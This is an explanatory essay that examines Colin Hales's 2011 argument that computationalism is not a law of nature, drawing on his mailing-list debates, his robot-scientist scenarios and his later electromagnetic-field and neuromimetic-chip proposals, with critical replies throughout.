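# Colin Hales's argument that computationalism is not a law of nature

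## What Hales set out to refute

*On the status of computationalism as a law of nature* (2011) is a paper by Colin Hales, an engineer and neuroscientist at the University of Melbourne, in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* (volume 3, issue 1, pages 55 to 89). It examines computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computing, so that a machine running the right program would have a mind. Hales imagines a scientist that is only a computer program in a robot body, compares it with a human scientist in three scenarios, and concludes that computationalism is false.

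Hales goes further than the many people who regard computationalism as an unproven working assumption. In the abstract he calls it "false, with certainty in one very specific, critical place". He is more cautious about two larger claims, writing only that the result "lends support" to them. One is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with intelligence as general as a human's, will not succeed on computationalist principles. The other is that running abstract models of human cognition will never create a mind.

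The article is paywalled, but its argument is publicly available in the abstract and in posts Hales sent in August 2009 to the Everything List, an email forum for theories on which all possible universes exist. In the posts, he described a 30-page refutation of computationalism then in peer review. It appears to be the same work, because the artificial scientist and the main counterexample match. The posts supply definitions and reasoning missing from the abstract, but they are quick and sometimes irritable, and Hales may have tightened the wording before publication.

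### The definition

Computationalism is usually a claim about minds. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, David Chalmers divides it into two claims, that the right computational structure is enough for having a mind and that computation provides a general framework for explaining cognitive processes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, the computational theory of cognition holds that the computations a cognitive system performs causally explain its behaviour. Someone can accept all these claims about cognition without holding any view about other natural systems, such as rivers or planets.

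Hales's working definition is much wider. Its text survives in a reply by Bruno Marchal (2009), a logician on the list, in *Re: Can mind be a computation if physics is fundamental?*. Computationalism, which Hales abbreviates as COMP, is the claim that a formal model of some "natural thing X", run on a computer, is equivalent to X if the model is detailed enough and has a suitable body (for a scientist, a robot with sensors). X can be anything in nature, and Hales told Marchal that "mind as computation" is one specific case.

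Hales's definition requires the model to be "sufficiently" detailed and "sufficiently" embodied but sets no threshold, so a defender can answer any failed model by asking for a finer one. He avoids this problem by granting his opponent a complete working model of a scientist and arguing that it still fails. He also explains "equivalence" as both "identity" and "indistinguishability at the level of the model", which are different conditions. A good computed model of a river matches the river on every quantity in the model, such as depth and flow, but it can't irrigate a field. Computationalism about rivers is therefore close to trivial if equivalence means indistinguishability at the level of the model, while hardly anybody believes it if equivalence means identity.

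A computationalist might accept the stronger gloss for minds. Chalmers, for example, holds that mentality is an "organizational invariant", meaning that it depends on the pattern of causes and effects in a system, whatever the system is made of. On this view, a computer that reproduced the pattern of a brain would have a mind, although one that reproduced the pattern of a river would contain no water. So a computationalist of Chalmers's kind can give up the general thesis that Hales targets and keep the claim about minds.

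The X in Hales's counterexample is a human scientist, so a real failure of computationalism there would damage the narrow thesis as well as the wide one. Hales is therefore not necessarily attacking a straw man. But his case against the narrow thesis depends entirely on this counterexample, because showing that computationalism fails for some other natural thing would not show that it fails for minds.

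Marchal objected to the definition on the list, calling it "ambiguous" and saying that it seemed to presuppose natural things. It was also not what he meant by "comp", which is roughly "I am a machine". He thought Hales was confusing this with the claim that the universe is a machine. Marchal believed he had a proof that the two claims are incompatible, because if I am a machine, physics must emerge from an infinite sum of computational histories and cannot be a single computation. He also thought it obvious that if a digital machine could describe the universe, I would be a machine. Together, these premises imply that the claim that the universe is a machine contradicts itself, while "I am a machine" could still be true.

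Marchal wrote, "We agree on the conclusion", but rejected both Hales's vocabulary and his reasoning. He conceded that Hales's position was coherent. In his view, someone who insists on a basic physical world can give up the claim "I am a machine", provided he also refuses a digital replacement for his brain and accepts actual infinities inside it, which Marchal found very implausible.

Hales replied that he had not invented the definition but had read it "in the literature in various forms and summarised". If the definition was broken, he said, a lot of other people had it wrong too. He said that natural things meant the real world that scientists study. He found nothing scientifically meaningful in the statement "I am a machine".

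Hales has a point about the literature. Hernández-Espinosa, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, in *Is there any real substance to the claims for a 'new computationalism'?*, call computationalism "a relatively vague term" for attempts to apply Turing's model of computation to minds, physics, mathematics and more. But Hales's 2009 summary goes beyond the definition he had quoted in an earlier paper from the cognitive scientist Randall Beer, on which a system's behaviour derives from its having the right representations and computational processes. In Hales's summary, computationalism is the claim that a computed description of a thing is equivalent to the thing. A computationalist could accept Beer's definition and reject that claim. Miłkowski, in *Objections to Computationalism. A Short Survey*, argues that practically all the popular objections depend on uncharitable or incorrect readings of the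 view, and this criticism applies to Hales to some extent.

### Natural and artificial computation

Hales thought most people confused two things that are both called "computation". The first, which he called natural computation, is whatever physical nature does, if we choose to describe physics as computing. The second, artificial computation, is what a standard computer does when it runs a model. A standard computer is in principle a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules.

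The labels do not commit Hales to believing that the universe is a computer. In *Zuse's Thesis*, Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak say they think that view is false. They distinguish it from the claim that a computer could calculate what certain physical systems do, and from Roger Penrose's argument that physics is partly uncomputable. Hales's argument does not depend on any of these three positions. He called the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure, "perfectly right but simply irrelevant".

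In the post to which Marchal replied, Hales wrote that scientists can describe how the world appears to them, and can also describe how a world might be built so as to contain an observer. He compared the first kind of description to the rules of chess, which predict future positions on the board and involve no causes, and the second to an account of how chess players behave. He objected that a computer running either description can tell us something about the world but does not produce another piece of it. Two years later, in Craig Weinberg's thread *Turing Machines* (2011), Hales was still distinguishing reality as computation from computing a model inside reality.

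Hales reasoned that if computationalism is true, a natural thing and its computed model should never differ. He therefore treated computationalism as a law of nature, a general claim about the world that a single exception refutes. He argued by *reductio ad absurdum*, assuming that computationalism is true, building the artificial scientist that it permits, and looking for one difference between that scientist and a human. He reported finding one, along with two weaker failures that depended on it.

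One exception does refute an unrestricted law, so Hales's logic is sound to that extent. But the exception shows only that the law doesn't always hold, and scientists often respond by narrowing the law. Engineers still use Ohm's law for copper wire, for example, even though it fails for a diode. To conclude from one exception to computationalism that computation will never create a mind, Hales needs the exception to be something a mind requires.

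### Formal and informal systems

The difference he settled on concerns rules. A formal system is a fixed set of symbols with rules for deriving statements mechanically. Hales counts any program as a formal system, even one that rewrites itself, because it follows further rules to do so. He called human beings informal systems. In an exchange quoted in the same thread by a list member signing as ronaldheld (2009), Hales explained that what people say can be inconsistent, nobody knows everything, and people can break rules. As evidence, he pointed to healthy people with the same senses and the same kind of brain who "rationally" adopt contradictory beliefs. On this view, a scientist is a "correctable liar", because a newly stated hypothesis looks no different from a lie.

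Brent Meeker, another member of the list, was not persuaded. He said he could write a simple program that produced some of the same statements as humans, and asked where the contradiction was. He thought a formal system could be wrong and discover its error through new information, as anyone does. He also asked for a definition of "informal system" and how to tell one from a system that nobody had formalised yet.

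Several days later, in a message that Quentin Anciaux (2009) quoted in the same thread, Hales defined "informal" in the sense of the logician Kurt Gödel, as "simultaneous inconsistency and incompleteness". Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of mechanical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements it can neither prove nor refute. Hales's definition meets Meeker's request for one but doesn't answer his question about how to tell.

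Hales's appeal to Gödel is also weaker than it seems. He is right that no formal system in classical logic fits his description of people as both inconsistent and incomplete, because an inconsistent system proves every statement and so cannot be incomplete. But a program can follow its rules exactly and still produce output that is both inconsistent and incomplete. For example, a two-line program can print "it is raining", then print "it is not raining", and stop. Hales's evidence is about what people say and believe, so it doesn't show whether the underlying machinery runs on rules.

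Anciaux also challenged this point. He had first accused Hales of assuming at the outset that AI can't do science and then concluding the same thing. Hales answered, in the message that contains his definition, that he started only from the demand for zero difference between the natural and the computed. Anciaux replied that the assumption came in with the claim that the human brain is an informal system. If computationalism is true, a mind is a program plus data, so a human being is a formal system. To assume that humans are informal is therefore to assume that computationalism is false, which is what Hales set out to prove. Hales may well have started where he said he did, but the difference he found depends on humans being informal, and his only evidence for that was human disagreement.

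He thought others shared his view. In the same message he cited James Fetzer's book *Computers and Cognition* and a 1999 paper in which the logician Selmer Bringsjord concludes that computationalism is dead. Hales considered Bringsjord's argument essentially the same as his own, but preferred his own for its Gödelian approach.

### Why a scientist

Hales had chosen science as his benchmark before he wrote the refutation. In January 2009 he announced *A scientifically sound, objective test for consciousness* (2009) to the list, and *An Empirical Framework for Objective Testing for P-Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Hales, 2009) gives the details. P-consciousness, or phenomenal consciousness, is the felt, first-person side of experience.

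Hales chose original science partly because nobody can script it. He retold a story about the mathematician John von Neumann, who supposedly told a heckler that if someone would say precisely what a machine cannot do, he could build a machine to do it. Hales answered by asking for a discovery about something nobody yet knows. Anyone who could describe that discovery precisely would already have made it, so a machine built from the description would be "an actor with a script".

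Scientists must observe, and for Hales observation is a conscious experience. The signals arriving at the body's surface are not enough, because infinitely many arrangements of the world would produce the same signals. A photon, for example, has the same effect on the retina whether it came from across the room or across the galaxy. Yet scientists find laws that hold for other observers in other places. Hales infers that experience supplies the missing connection to distant causes, and that anything doing real science on something new must have experience.

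The last inference is the doubtful one, because the brain builds experience out of those same ambiguous signals, by what Hales concedes are "as yet undescribed processes". Engineers routinely handle ambiguous measurements by adding assumptions about what the world is likely to contain. Brains could have evolved such assumptions, and a programmer could build them into a machine. Hales also cites the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems. But the theorems would apply to a brain's way of learning as much as to a computer's.

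In Hales's test, a robot low on battery charge explores a room with a hidden energy supply that it cannot recognise. It then moves to a second room, where objects repeatedly assemble themselves according to an unfamiliar rule, with a small reward each time. Hales's example is a chess knight's path of one step, a right turn and two more steps. When the robot returns to the first room, it can get its charge only by building the same pattern out of different objects. Humans, encased in hardware that limits them to the robot's abilities, would show what success looks like. Passing would count as evidence of experience, but failing would not be evidence against it.

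In that paper Hales called computationalism "at best a very suspect principle" and suggested that, if it was false, a computationalist machine could serve as the placebo. He did not bar such machines from entering. By August he was claiming a refutation, but he had opposed computationalism before either paper. In *Re: Kaboom* (Hales 2005), part of an exchange with Marchal, he signed off with "Bye bye COMP", arguing that human knowledge rests on experienced qualities and a computation has none. He returned to the benchmark in *The Revolutions of Scientific Structure* (2014), where he again equated building a conscious AGI with building an artificial scientist.

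Hales told the list that he wanted to end "the delusion of the AGI community that Turing-computing will ever create a mind", and that AGI researchers were "throwing away $millions based on a false belief". Anciaux thought Hales wanted computationalism to be false so badly that he had missed the flaw in his own argument. Hales replied that he had no preference and would go by the evidence from the natural world. He did want artificial general intelligence to succeed, by building the physical processes of a brain instead of computing a model of them.

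## Three tests of an artificial scientist

In the 2009 posts Hales called the formal model that runs his robot scientist *ts*, and treated it as a candidate law of nature describing how scientists behave. In the abstract of *On the status of computationalism as a law of nature* he puts the robot through three scenarios. Scenario A is about ignorance, B is about whether the robot could propose computationalism, and in C the robot studies itself. B matters most, and Hales calls it "more conclusive" than A.

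### Scenario A: knowing everything already

Hales claims in A that you can simulate a scientist if you already know everything, but that the simulation is then "possible but pointless". A builder who knew everything could write a program that produced every discovery, but would have no use for it. Hales therefore calls computationalism "trivially true" or "pragmatically false".

The abstract contains no further argument for A. The closest is in the 2009 paper on testing for consciousness, where Hales objects that a computationalist would have to "completely model a modeller of the exquisitely novel". Such a machine could describe new things only with models it already had or models produced by a built-in procedure. The new thing itself would not shape the result. He concludes that mimicking an original scientific act is logically impossible.

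A very small program is enough to cast doubt on this. Suppose it receives measurements of a falling body, with distance d in metres and time t in seconds. It follows fixed rules, which are to try the formulas d = kt, d = kt², d = kt³ and so on in order, set k from the first measurement, and move to the next formula whenever a prediction is wrong. The body falls 5 m in the first second, so the program starts with d = 5t. That predicts 10 m after 2 seconds, but the body has fallen 20 m. The program then tries d = 5t², which fits the 20 m and correctly predicts the next measurement, 45 m after 3 seconds.

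The programmer could write the program without knowing the law of falling bodies, because she needed only a list of formulas and a rule for discarding them. Hales seems to confuse reproducing a particular discovery, which requires the builder to know it in advance, with reproducing the ability to make discoveries, which does not. His robot has sensors and can get its answers from the real world. He would be right if the builder also had to simulate the world under study, since that would take a model of laws nobody has found yet.

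The program only found a formula that was already on its list, as Hales could point out. If the body had been sinking through oil and settling to a steady speed, no power of t would have fitted. But the programmer could instead have the program try every formula that a fixed alphabet can express, shortest first. This search would be far too slow for most purposes, so it wouldn't make a good scientist, but it would eventually reach any of those formulas. It also isn't obvious that people do anything different in kind when they invent a formula.

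Hales also cannot easily dismiss the example on the ground that Galileo made the discovery first, because in his own test the robot has to find a pattern that the experimenters devised. He defends this as a real scientific act, and notes that independent rediscovery has "quite a history" in science. His standard is whether the discoverer started without the answer. The program did, although its achievement is tiny. Engineers have since built far more elaborate systems on the same general plan. *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Gower, Korovin and colleagues, 2024) describes robot scientists, which combine AI with laboratory robotics to test hypotheses by real experiments.

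This shows that a program can discover something its builder didn't know, though not that a program could do all the science a human can. A depends on such discoveries being impossible.

### Scenario B: proposing that computationalism is true

In the abstract, Hales says that the artificial scientist "can never propose/debate that COMP is a law of nature", whereas humans obviously can. The reasoning is in his posts of August 2009, and comes to this:

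1. Suppose that computationalism is true, and build a robot scientist that runs *ts*.
2. The robot should then be indistinguishable from a human scientist when it does original science on the unknown.
3. A human scientist can propose that computationalism is a law of nature, and be wrong.
4. The robot cannot do this, because it is a formal system, with fixed rules, and can never know when it is wrong.
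5. The robot and the human are therefore distinguishable, which contradicts step 2.
6. So *ts* is not the law of nature for a scientist. Computationalism is false in this case, and therefore false as a general claim.

The conclusion follows if the earlier steps are true. Step 2 states what Hales means by computationalism, and only someone certain that computationalism is true would dispute step 3. The problem is step 4, whose meaning Hales did not keep fixed.

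Hales first wrote that the robot could never propose computationalism, because it is a formal system and only an informal system can produce the necessary statements. Besides his own simple program, Meeker pointed to Marchal's universal dovetailer, which runs all possible programs a little at a time and would produce every statement that humans make. Hales agreed and asked, "so what?" He now said the difference was that a human can postulate computationalism and be wrong, while the robot can never know when it is wrong. A week later he told Anciaux that the robot could construct the statements of the debate but would "never be able to detect a world in which COMP is false".

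This last version is much weaker than the abstract's wording, if "propose" and "debate" have their ordinary senses. A robot that can state a thesis, list the evidence on both sides and answer objections is debating in the ordinary sense. If Hales still held the view he gave Anciaux, "propose" in the abstract has to mean something like "propose, and be able to find out that one is wrong".

But a program can detect its own mistakes. The falling-body program was wrong after one second and had corrected itself after two, with no change to its rules. This supports Meeker's point about new information. He also asked whether Hales was treating the AI as a closed system but human scientists as open ones. A closed system only derives consequences from what it started with, whereas a robot with sensors is open. Hales's AI is open too, since he describes it as receiving "massive streams of numbers"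 from its robot body.

Hales might answer that falling bodies are too easy a case, and that he meant errors about computationalism itself. But if the human scientist whom the builders model is Hales, and computationalism is true, the robot will behave as he does. It will write a paper arguing that computationalism is false, and it will be wrong. So the assumption in step 1 leads us to expect a program that debates computationalism and is mistaken about it. Hales needs an independent reason why such a program could not exist.

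### Is human inconsistency such a reason?

Hales thought so, and regarded it as an observed fact that people are informal systems. When Meeker said Hales had merely asserted that informal systems can do what formal ones can't, Hales replied, "I didn't 'assert', I 'measured'", and pointed again to people's contradictory beliefs. He said scientists are wrong in "completely free, correctable ways" that a formal system cannot match.

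The contradictory beliefs are real, but they don't show how to tell an informal system from one that nobody has formalised yet, which was Meeker's question. A programmer who had never seen a chess program's code might find its moves free and unruly. Hales had no measurement that distinguishes a brain without rules from one whose rules are unknown.

Marchal told Hales that his reasoning from informality was "not convincing at all", and that it rested on a confusion of levels that another list member, Peter Jones, had been pointing to. He didn't elaborate in that message, but an example can illustrate the charge. Suppose a computer models a schoolboy who believes that 7 × 8 = 54. To model him accurately, the computer must do its own arithmetic correctly and still produce his wrong answer. The boy's mistake occurs at the level of what is being modelled, while the computer follows its own rules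 without exception, so human error and contradiction are compatible with an exact underlying mechanism.

Hales offered an answer of sorts when he told Anciaux that "formally handling inconsistency" is not the same as producing inconsistency by being an informal system. He is right that the two differ, since a database can flag two conflicting records without having inconsistent beliefs. But the modelled schoolboy's mistake, unlike a flagged record, governs what he says and does, and it may stop doing so if his teacher corrects him. Hales would have to say that the boy's mistake isn't real because a computer produced it, which assumes what he is trying to prove.

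Anciaux objected that Hales had assumed his conclusion, and Hales replied that his argument was a reductio. This reply is partly right. In a reductio you can use any fact that you can establish on other grounds, so Hales can assume computationalism and test it against facts about people. But his opponent must have reason to accept those facts, and a computationalist has reason to accept only that people contradict themselves. Hales also claimed that people do so because no program underlies their thinking, but he gave no separate evidence for this.

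Roger Penrose and the philosopher J. R. Lucas made better-known arguments from Gödel's theorem against mechanical minds. They argue that mathematicians reason consistently and can see, for any given consistent machine, truths that it can't prove. Critics reply that people aren't consistent. This objection doesn't apply to Hales, who starts from human inconsistency, but he also can't use Gödel's theorem to support his argument, because it limits only consistent systems.

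### Faked evidence

Hales's most interesting argument for step 4 was that broken rules and forgeries do not come labelled as such. Informal systems such as people could therefore fake all the evidence that reached the robot and "lead the COMP scientist by the nose". The robot might be completely confident and have no connection with reality. He thought it was "just plain never gonna work" to fix this by programming in what every forgery looks like.

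In the falling-body case, a prankster might alter the display to show 10 m at 2 seconds and 15 m at 3 seconds. The program would keep d = 5t, and each false reading would seem to confirm it. Hales is right that the program would be fooled and that no programmer could list all possible forgeries.

However, a person reading the same display would also settle on d = 5t. People don't have a list of all forgeries either, but they catch some by general methods, such as repeating the measurement with another clock or dropping something in another room. A program can do these things too, and it can test the hypothesis that the readings are false. Hales claimed that the robot has no way of knowing that forgery is possible. That doesn't follow from its lacking a list of forgeries, because representing a possibility doesn't require knowing every form it might take.

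In the same message to Anciaux, Hales also conceded that a brilliant virtual reality "could 100% fool a human and we'd never know". He added that it need not be made of computation, which is true but makes no difference to the person inside it. He had already acknowledged in the 2009 paper that consciousness can misrepresent things and "be fooled", and he told the list that one can "never truly know reality", only get ever closer to knowing it.

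With these concessions, the contrast between robot and human largely disappears, since both may detect an imperfect fake but not a perfect one. Hales found a contrast because he compared a robot whose evidence is entirely fake with a human whose evidence is mostly genuine.

Even accurate evidence never makes a theory certain. The formula d = 5t² + ct(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) agrees with d = 5t² at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds whatever the value of c, because the added term is zero then. At 4 seconds the two differ by 24c metres. A person or program that has seen only the earlier measurements needs some other reason to prefer the simpler formula, and may still be wrong.

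Hales's remaining argument was about experience. He told Anciaux that the difference between robot and human goes away only if you "project a human viewpoint" into the robot, and he told Meeker that he had written a whole section of his paper to stop readers from doing so. On his account, the robot has no world "out there", only a category called "out there" into which it sorts numbers, and we must imagine it working "in the dark". He therefore treated the virtual-reality concession as harmless, because in his view a human who makes a mistake has misread a world they are in touch with, whereas the robot was never in touch with one.

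The argument therefore assumes that the robot has no experience and that it cannot do real science without experience. Hales's reason for the first assumption is that, if computationalism is true, the robot needs only to manipulate symbols. But a computationalist about minds who thinks the right computation is enough for science may well think it is enough for experience too. On that view, a robot running a complete model of a scientist has the scientist's experience, and anyone who forbids readers to imagine the robot having experience has abandoned computationalism, which the reductio assumes, before reaching a contradiction.

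Other computationalists hold only that computation explains intelligent behaviour and make no claim about experience. They can agree that the robot has no experience, so Hales must show that nothing without experience can do science. He relied on his 2009 argument from ambiguous sensor signals, which only weakly supports a conclusion he called certain.

### Scenario C: the robot studies itself

In test C, the robot studies itself and humans scientifically, looking for the law of nature "which results in itself". That law would be *ts*, so the robot would be trying to rediscover what its builders had to know to build it. The builders don't yet know this law. In his 2014 book, Hales complained that scientists learn their craft by imitating mentors, that nobody has written down the laws of scientific behaviour, and that no discipline has the job of studying it.

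This circularity does not logically prevent a program from having a complete description of itself. As an exercise, programmers write programs that print their own full source code. The hard part would be finding the description by observation.

Hales writes in the abstract that if a robot built on computationalist principles passed a test of scientific behaviour, this would be evidence for computationalism. He calls the test "quite practical" and says it applies to a machine of any design. It appears to be the two-room test he published in 2009. When he announced that test to the list, he said it was possible but neither easy nor cheap.

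The 2009 paper contains several safeguards against a robot that merely recites an answer. The robot's builders may know the size, weight and abilities it must have, but nothing about the rooms. The people who design the rooms may not help to build or test the robot. The robot's first visit to the room with the hidden energy supply is a check that it doesn't already know the pattern. The time limits come from trials with humans. Hales also suggested a test with mirrors, because a mirror can produce the same visual signals as a different arrangement of objects. To pass, the robot would have to work out that a mirror was there and act accordingly.

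Hales would count a pass as evidence that the robot has experience, but many others would give it less weight. Someone who doubts that science requires experience could accept the robot as a competent scientist and still doubt that it felt anything.

C also contains a second attack on computationalism. The robot has to study people, who sometimes lie, and Hales expects a formal system to be unable to cope with liars. This repeats the forgery argument with human testimony in place of instrument readings. It has the same weakness, because human psychologists also study people who lie to them and are sometimes fooled.

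The 2009 paper contains a remedy. Hales argues there that scientists' statements about their own work are not admissible evidence of how they work. "You cannot ask them", he writes, and one has to observe them unobtrusively. A robot could do that. Computers can also cope with some false statements directly. Around 1980, computer scientists proved that four computers exchanging messages can reach agreement even if one sends the others arbitrary falsehoods, and the other three don't need to know in advance which one it is. The method fails if too many participants send falsehoods, but a human investigator surrounded by liars would also struggle.

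C is hard to reconcile with the certainty that Hales claims for B. If B proves that computationalism is false, no experiment can support computationalism, and a robot that passed the test would show only that something had gone wrong with the test. If a pass would be evidence for computationalism, B is not a proof. Perhaps Hales meant only to say what a pass would signify, and was sure that no computer would pass.

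A failure would settle much less. Computationalism requires that some sufficiently detailed model work, so one robot's failure counts against that robot's program. Hales himself wrote in 2009 that failing "refutes the design". A pass could be more damaging to B, especially in a version of the test that he mentioned briefly, in which experimenters repeatedly expose the robot to contradictory or misleading laws. A computer that passed those trials would have found out that it had been misled, which is impossible according to step 4.

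## Why Hales says a computed brain is not a brain

Hales has another argument against computationalism that does not rely on the artificial scientist. He presented it to general readers in a 2012 article for The Conversation, *The modern phlogiston*. A computer running a physics model of fire does not burst into flames. A trainee pilot can fly 16,384 km in a simulator, stall a jetliner over a shopping mall, and step out into the building where they started, having killed no one. Nobody expects otherwise, however accurate the model is. Hales asks why anyone expects a computed model of a brain to be different.

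Hales uses "simulation" to mean computing a model of a process, and "replication" to mean making the process itself happen in an artificial object. An aeroplane replicates flight, while a flight simulator only simulates it.

Hales does not use Gödel, formal systems or forged evidence here, so the argument could stand even if all three scenarios fail. In scenario B he tried to show that a computed scientist would be less capable than a human one in some respect, whereas in the fire argument he allows the model any degree of accuracy and still denies that it is the real thing.

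Hales also argues for building the physics of a brain first and learning the theory from it. He points out that people cooked with fire long before they had a theory of combustion, and that the Wright brothers flew before anyone had worked out the detailed physics of flight. But cooks and aviators could see at once whether they had succeeded, whereas someone who builds artificial brain tissue can't see whether it has experiences.

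### Resch's dilemma

Jason Resch, a member of the Everything List, challenged Hales on this in August 2011, in a thread that Weinberg had opened with a video of a working Turing machine. Hales had remarked that being such a machine would be like being "the pile of gear in the video", whatever was on the tape. Resch asked him to imagine God using one to compute the position of every particle in a universe, moment by moment. Resch listed nine things that might happen in the simulation, from stars forming to intelligent beings debating this topic over a computer network. Hales rejected all nine. He said that a machine on God's desk is outside our reality and has no bearing on machines we build inside it.

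Resch replied that an advanced civilisation could run the machine instead. He then argued that if computers cannot achieve AGI, either nobody can accurately simulate the physics and chemistry of the brain, or human intelligence is something beyond the behaviour that the brain produces. He asked Hales which of the two he believed.

Hales accepted neither option. He called simulating the brain's physics "quite possible, just irrelevant", because a simulation only predicts how the universe appears to an observer. The other option sounded "very strange" to him. He said that "replication is not simulation" and that human intelligence came from natural processes, not from the models scientists make of them.

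This doesn't escape the dilemma as far as intelligence goes. Suppose engineers accurately simulate a whole brain and connect it to a robot body, with cameras and microphones supplying the input and the computed motor nerve signals driving real motors. The robot will do the sorts of things the person would do. In Hales's two-room test, it would find the hidden pattern and rebuild it from different objects. Hales could deny that this robot is intelligent, but then he means something beyond behaviour by "intelligence", which is Resch's second option. Or he could predict that the robot would fail the test, but then the simulation has left something out, which is Resch's first option.

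Weinberg agreed with Hales "pretty much down the line" but was more willing to take a position on Resch's two options. He in effect accepted both, since he thought that a simulation could not necessarily predict a brain's behaviour over time and that any intelligence is something beyond the behaviour of matter.

Hales's answer is much stronger when applied to consciousness, which Resch's question left out. Someone can consistently hold that the robot would do everything the person does and feel nothing. An accurate simulation would then be possible but irrelevant, as Hales said. But he gave the answer to defend a claim about AGI, and it fails as a defence of that claim.

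### Adding or burning?

Some simulations do what the original does. Suppose a programmer simulates an old pocket calculator down to its circuits. If you enter 7 + 5, the program displays 12, and this is as much a sum as the original calculator's. The simulation lacks the calculator's weight, but it doesn't need weight to add. Similarly, a simulated thermostat can control the temperature of a real house if someone wires it to the boiler. The dispute is over whether thinking is more like adding or more like burning, and Hales can't settle it by listing things that are like burning.

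A member of an AGI mailing list where Hales argued his case for years made a similar point in December 2020, writing that a printed copy of *Moby-Dick* shares no physics with the audiobook but contains the same story. Another member had objected in 2019 that electric heaters give warmth and hot-air balloons fly without resembling anything in nature. On this view, a computer relates to a brain as an aeroplane does to a bird, and Hales is wrong to compare it to a flight simulator.

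Hales later granted part of this in *Electromagnetism's Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap* (2022), written with the psychologist Marissa Ericson. They compare the brain with a kidney, which purifies blood, and with fire, which gives off heat. They accept that a model of the brain's information processing transforms information as the brain apparently does, and that only brains have this relationship to their models. But they say the model would lack the first-person perspective, which the brain produces as fire produces heat, and whatever work that perspective does in the brain.

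Chalmers holds that a mind depends on a system's pattern of causes and effects, and he offers a general test for what a simulation preserves. In passages that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad quoted and disputed online in 2000, Chalmers asks whether a property survives when you change a system's parts but keep that pattern. Digestion doesn't survive, because if you gradually replace the parts of a digestive system with metal ones that interact in the same pattern, eventually nothing breaks down any food. Chalmers argues that mental properties do survive this kind of replacement.

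Chalmers's account of computation also bears on Hales's remark about the pile of gear. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, he argues that a physical system runs a computation only if its causes and effects mirror the computation's steps, including those it would have taken from other starting states. To run a computation with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, a system must meet at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such conditions, so an ordinary wall won't do it by accident. Chalmers counts the marks on a Turing machine's tape as part of the machine's physical state. With different marks, the same gear goes through a different series of causes and effects, so Hales needs a reason for saying that the tape makes no difference to what it is like to be the machine.

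Chalmers argues that experience depends on this pattern by imagining a person with a silicon circuit installed beside one of her neural circuits. The two do exactly the same causal job, and a switch selects which one is in use. If experience depended on the material, flipping the switch could change how things look to her. But she would still be disposed to act and speak in the same ways, so she would never notice the change, even if someone flipped the switch repeatedly. Chalmers finds this absurd. It is odd but not contradictory, and Hales could accept it. He would then also have to accept that nothing the person said or did could ever show that the material mattered.

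Harnad saw a limit to the comparison with flight. A simulated plane visibly fails to fly, but a computer that could do everything a mind can do would show no such failure. Harnad didn't think this would prove that the computer had a mind. "Minds FEEL," he wrote, and feelings might be more like hurricanes than like computation. He also left open the possibility that no pure computer could do everything people do, because that ability, like flying, might depend on properties that aren't computational.

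The calculator is the better comparison for intelligence, because we judge intelligence by what a system can do. Either the calculator or fire might be the right comparison for consciousness. The fire example makes it easy to imagine that a computed brain would feel nothing, but it isn't evidence for that claim, and to support it Hales has to say which physical ingredient the computer lacks.

### The missing physics

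Hales says a computed brain lacks the real brain's electromagnetic field. A nerve impulse is a brief change of voltage that travels along a neuron as charged atoms pass through channels in its membrane. The moving charges produce electric and magnetic fields, which reach beyond the cell and add together across the brain. Electrodes on the scalp record a faint trace of these fields as an electroencephalogram (EEG). In his 2012 article, Hales compared the impulses to an old telephone exchange and the field to mobile phones, and said that cognition involves both. He told Resch that real artificial cognition would need impulses coupled to a large unified field, and would have an EEG like a human's.

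In *Can computers ever be conscious?* (2025), a podcast interview with Tam Hunt, Hales dates the neglect of the brain's electromagnetic field to 1952, when Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a model of the nerve impulse that treats the membrane as an electrical circuit. Hales calls their work "breathtaking science", but thinks neuroscientists, and indirectly AI researchers, learned from it to reduce the impulse to a "ping". He objects that this throws away a gigantic amount of information. The amount alone doesn't show that the loss is important, since describing the motion of every molecule in a boiling kettle would also take a gigantic amount of information. The loss matters to the extent that the field's detail affects what the neurons do.

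The brain's electromagnetic field has some effect on its activity. Poom (2026), in *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience*, reviews experiments in which activity spread through brain tissue, across gaps of up to 0.4 mm, after researchers had blocked the synapses, the junctions where neurons normally pass signals. In other experiments, weak fields of about natural strength synchronised activity in the cortex. Scientists had largely abandoned the idea that these fields matter decades earlier, after insulating plates on the surface of animals' brains made little difference to behaviour. Poom replies that the plates disturbed only surface waves, and that the animals' behaviour couldn't show whether their experience had changed.

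These findings support Hales's complaint that a model without fields may be incomplete. They don't support his claim that a computer is the wrong tool, because a programmer can add the fields to the model and a computer can calculate them. Hales and Ericson themselves propose to design artificial neurons by solving Maxwell's equations, which govern electric and magnetic fields.

Hales and Ericson argue by elimination that the electromagnetic field must be responsible for consciousness. The nuclear forces operate inside atomic nuclei, and gravity is at least 16 orders of magnitude weaker than electromagnetism, so they conclude that from the atom upwards a brain is effectively nothing but electromagnetic field. But they say the same is true of a car, a computer and lunch, so being electromagnetic can't explain why a brain is conscious and lunch isn't. The difference must be in how the brain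 organises its field. Chalmers could agree with that, but he would add that only the pattern of causes and effects matters, whereas Hales thinks the physical field itself does.

Neither Hales nor Poom can yet show that the field matters in this way. Hales and Ericson admit they can't really explain why or how a field gives rise to experience. Poom, who favours field theories, concedes that most of them are hard to test because they don't specify which configurations are conscious. The field is also difficult to alter without altering the neurons that produce it.

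### The chip

In a 2020 preprint, *The Model-less Neuromimetic Chip and its Normalization of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence*, Hales proposes a design that would reproduce the field in hardware. Engineers already make "neuromorphic" chips, whose circuits imitate some features of neurons, but Hales classes these with general-purpose computers because they still run a model. His "neuromimetic" chip would be made of inorganic material that produces electric and magnetic fields like those in brain tissue, and those fields would act on one another directly, with no model of the brain. He expects a large enough version to give off a signal resembling an EEG.

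According to Hales and Ericson, engineers would first compute the fields a design should produce, then send the design to a chip foundry. Foundries now routinely make features about 5 nanometres across, roughly the scale at which a neuron's membrane generates its field. In 2022 Hales and Ericson could find no device that replicated the brain's fields in this way.

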